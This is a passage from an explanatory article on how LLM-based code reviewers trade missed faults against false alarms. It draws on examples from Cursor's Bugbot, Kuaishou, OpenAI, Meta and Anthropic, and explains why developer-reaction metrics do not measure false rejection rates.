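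Ullah and Serwadda chose this rule assuming that a person reviews whatever the jury refuses. Without that review, adding jury members would make overcorrection worse. The figures for faulty queries are also imprecise, because most of the models that wrote the queries got nearly every task right and so produced few faulty ones.

Bugbot, the automatic reviewer of the coding tool Cursor, has used something close to voting over equivalent inputs. It made eight passes over each change, with the parts of the change in a different random order each time, according to a description that a user quotes in the forum thread *Bug bot efficiency*. It dropped any problem that only one pass had found, then had another model check for false alarms. Order should not affect whether a change is faulty, so this is a practical use of an invariance relation. Another post on the forum, *Building a better Bugbot*,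 calls the vote surprisingly effective, but neither post gives error rates.

### How deployed reviewers set the balance

LLM code reviewers in everyday use mostly comment on a proposed change instead of giving one verdict on a program. Their builders have to decide how many real faults the reviewers may miss in order to spare developers false alarms.

*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the video company Kuaishou. Several copies of a model review a change, and the system then merges their comments and drops any that only one copy made. A validator scores each remaining comment from 1 to 7 on whether it is a trivial complaint, whether the problem is real, and how serious the problem is. The system removes low-scoring comments before the developer sees them.

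The researchers tested the system on past changes that had caused costly faults. With the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, the validator had these effects:

| | Without validator | With validator |
|---|---|---|
| Changes whose key fault the system found | 31.1% | 20.0% |
| Comments that were wrong or irrelevant | 87.8% | 75.4% |

The validator therefore discarded more than a third of the faults the system had found, and three quarters of the remaining comments were still false alarms. Lu's team judged the trade-off worthwhile because an index that balances faults found against false alarms rose from 17.5 to 22.1. A company that loses hundreds of thousands of dollars to one missed fault might weigh the two differently. The system found only 14 of 45 faults without the validator and 9 with it, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

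OpenAI states the trade as a formula. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, weigh the expected benefit of a comment against the cost of checking it and the damage from a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the comment is right, S the cost it saves if so, V the cost of checking it, and F the damage if it is wrong:

> value of a comment = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

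The value is positive when p is greater than (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage. If catching a bug would save 10 hours, the reviewer should comment when the comment is at least 5% likely to be right. If it would save 40 minutes, the threshold rises to 50%. A complaint about a typing error may save less time than it takes to read, in which case it isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right.

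Trębacz and colleagues prioritize avoiding false alarms over finding every fault, because developers stop using a reviewer that is often wrong. In the automatic checks that train OpenAI's coding models, they tolerate more false alarms to catch more faults. They found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole project and run code. This supports running the code even where no benchmark supplies the tests.

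Meta reverses the filter's order and runs code before it consults the judges. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026), the judges receive a generated test that has failed, a record of the failure, the code change, and a guess at what the developer intended. They rate how likely the failure is to reveal an unexpected bug, and people then review the ratings. Every objection comes with a failure that a developer can reproduce, although the judges may still mistake an intended change for a bug.

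### What field data leave out

Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. Bugbot's makers track the share of reported problems that developers fix before merging.

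None of these figures is a false rejection rate, because none includes the number of correct changes that the reviewer examined. Suppose two reviewers each comment on 100 changes, and 47 of each reviewer's comments are false objections to correct code. If the first reviewer examined 1,000 correct changes and the second examined 200, their false rejection rates are 4.7% and 23.5%, although developers would see the same share of useful comments from both. A false rejection rate cannot be calculated from the Kuaishou test either, because every change in it contained a fault.

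A developer's response to a comment is also an unreliable label. A developer told that a function should raise an error for an empty list may add the check because that is quicker than arguing. The record then shows a successful comment, even if the specification never required the check. An ignored comment may be right but not urgent. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even experienced engineers struggled to assess comments on code that was not their own. She had dismissed one comment on her own old code and needed an hour to discover that it was right.

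To measure a false rejection rate, a team has to submit changes it knows to be correct, such as checked rewrites of well-tested code, and count the objections.
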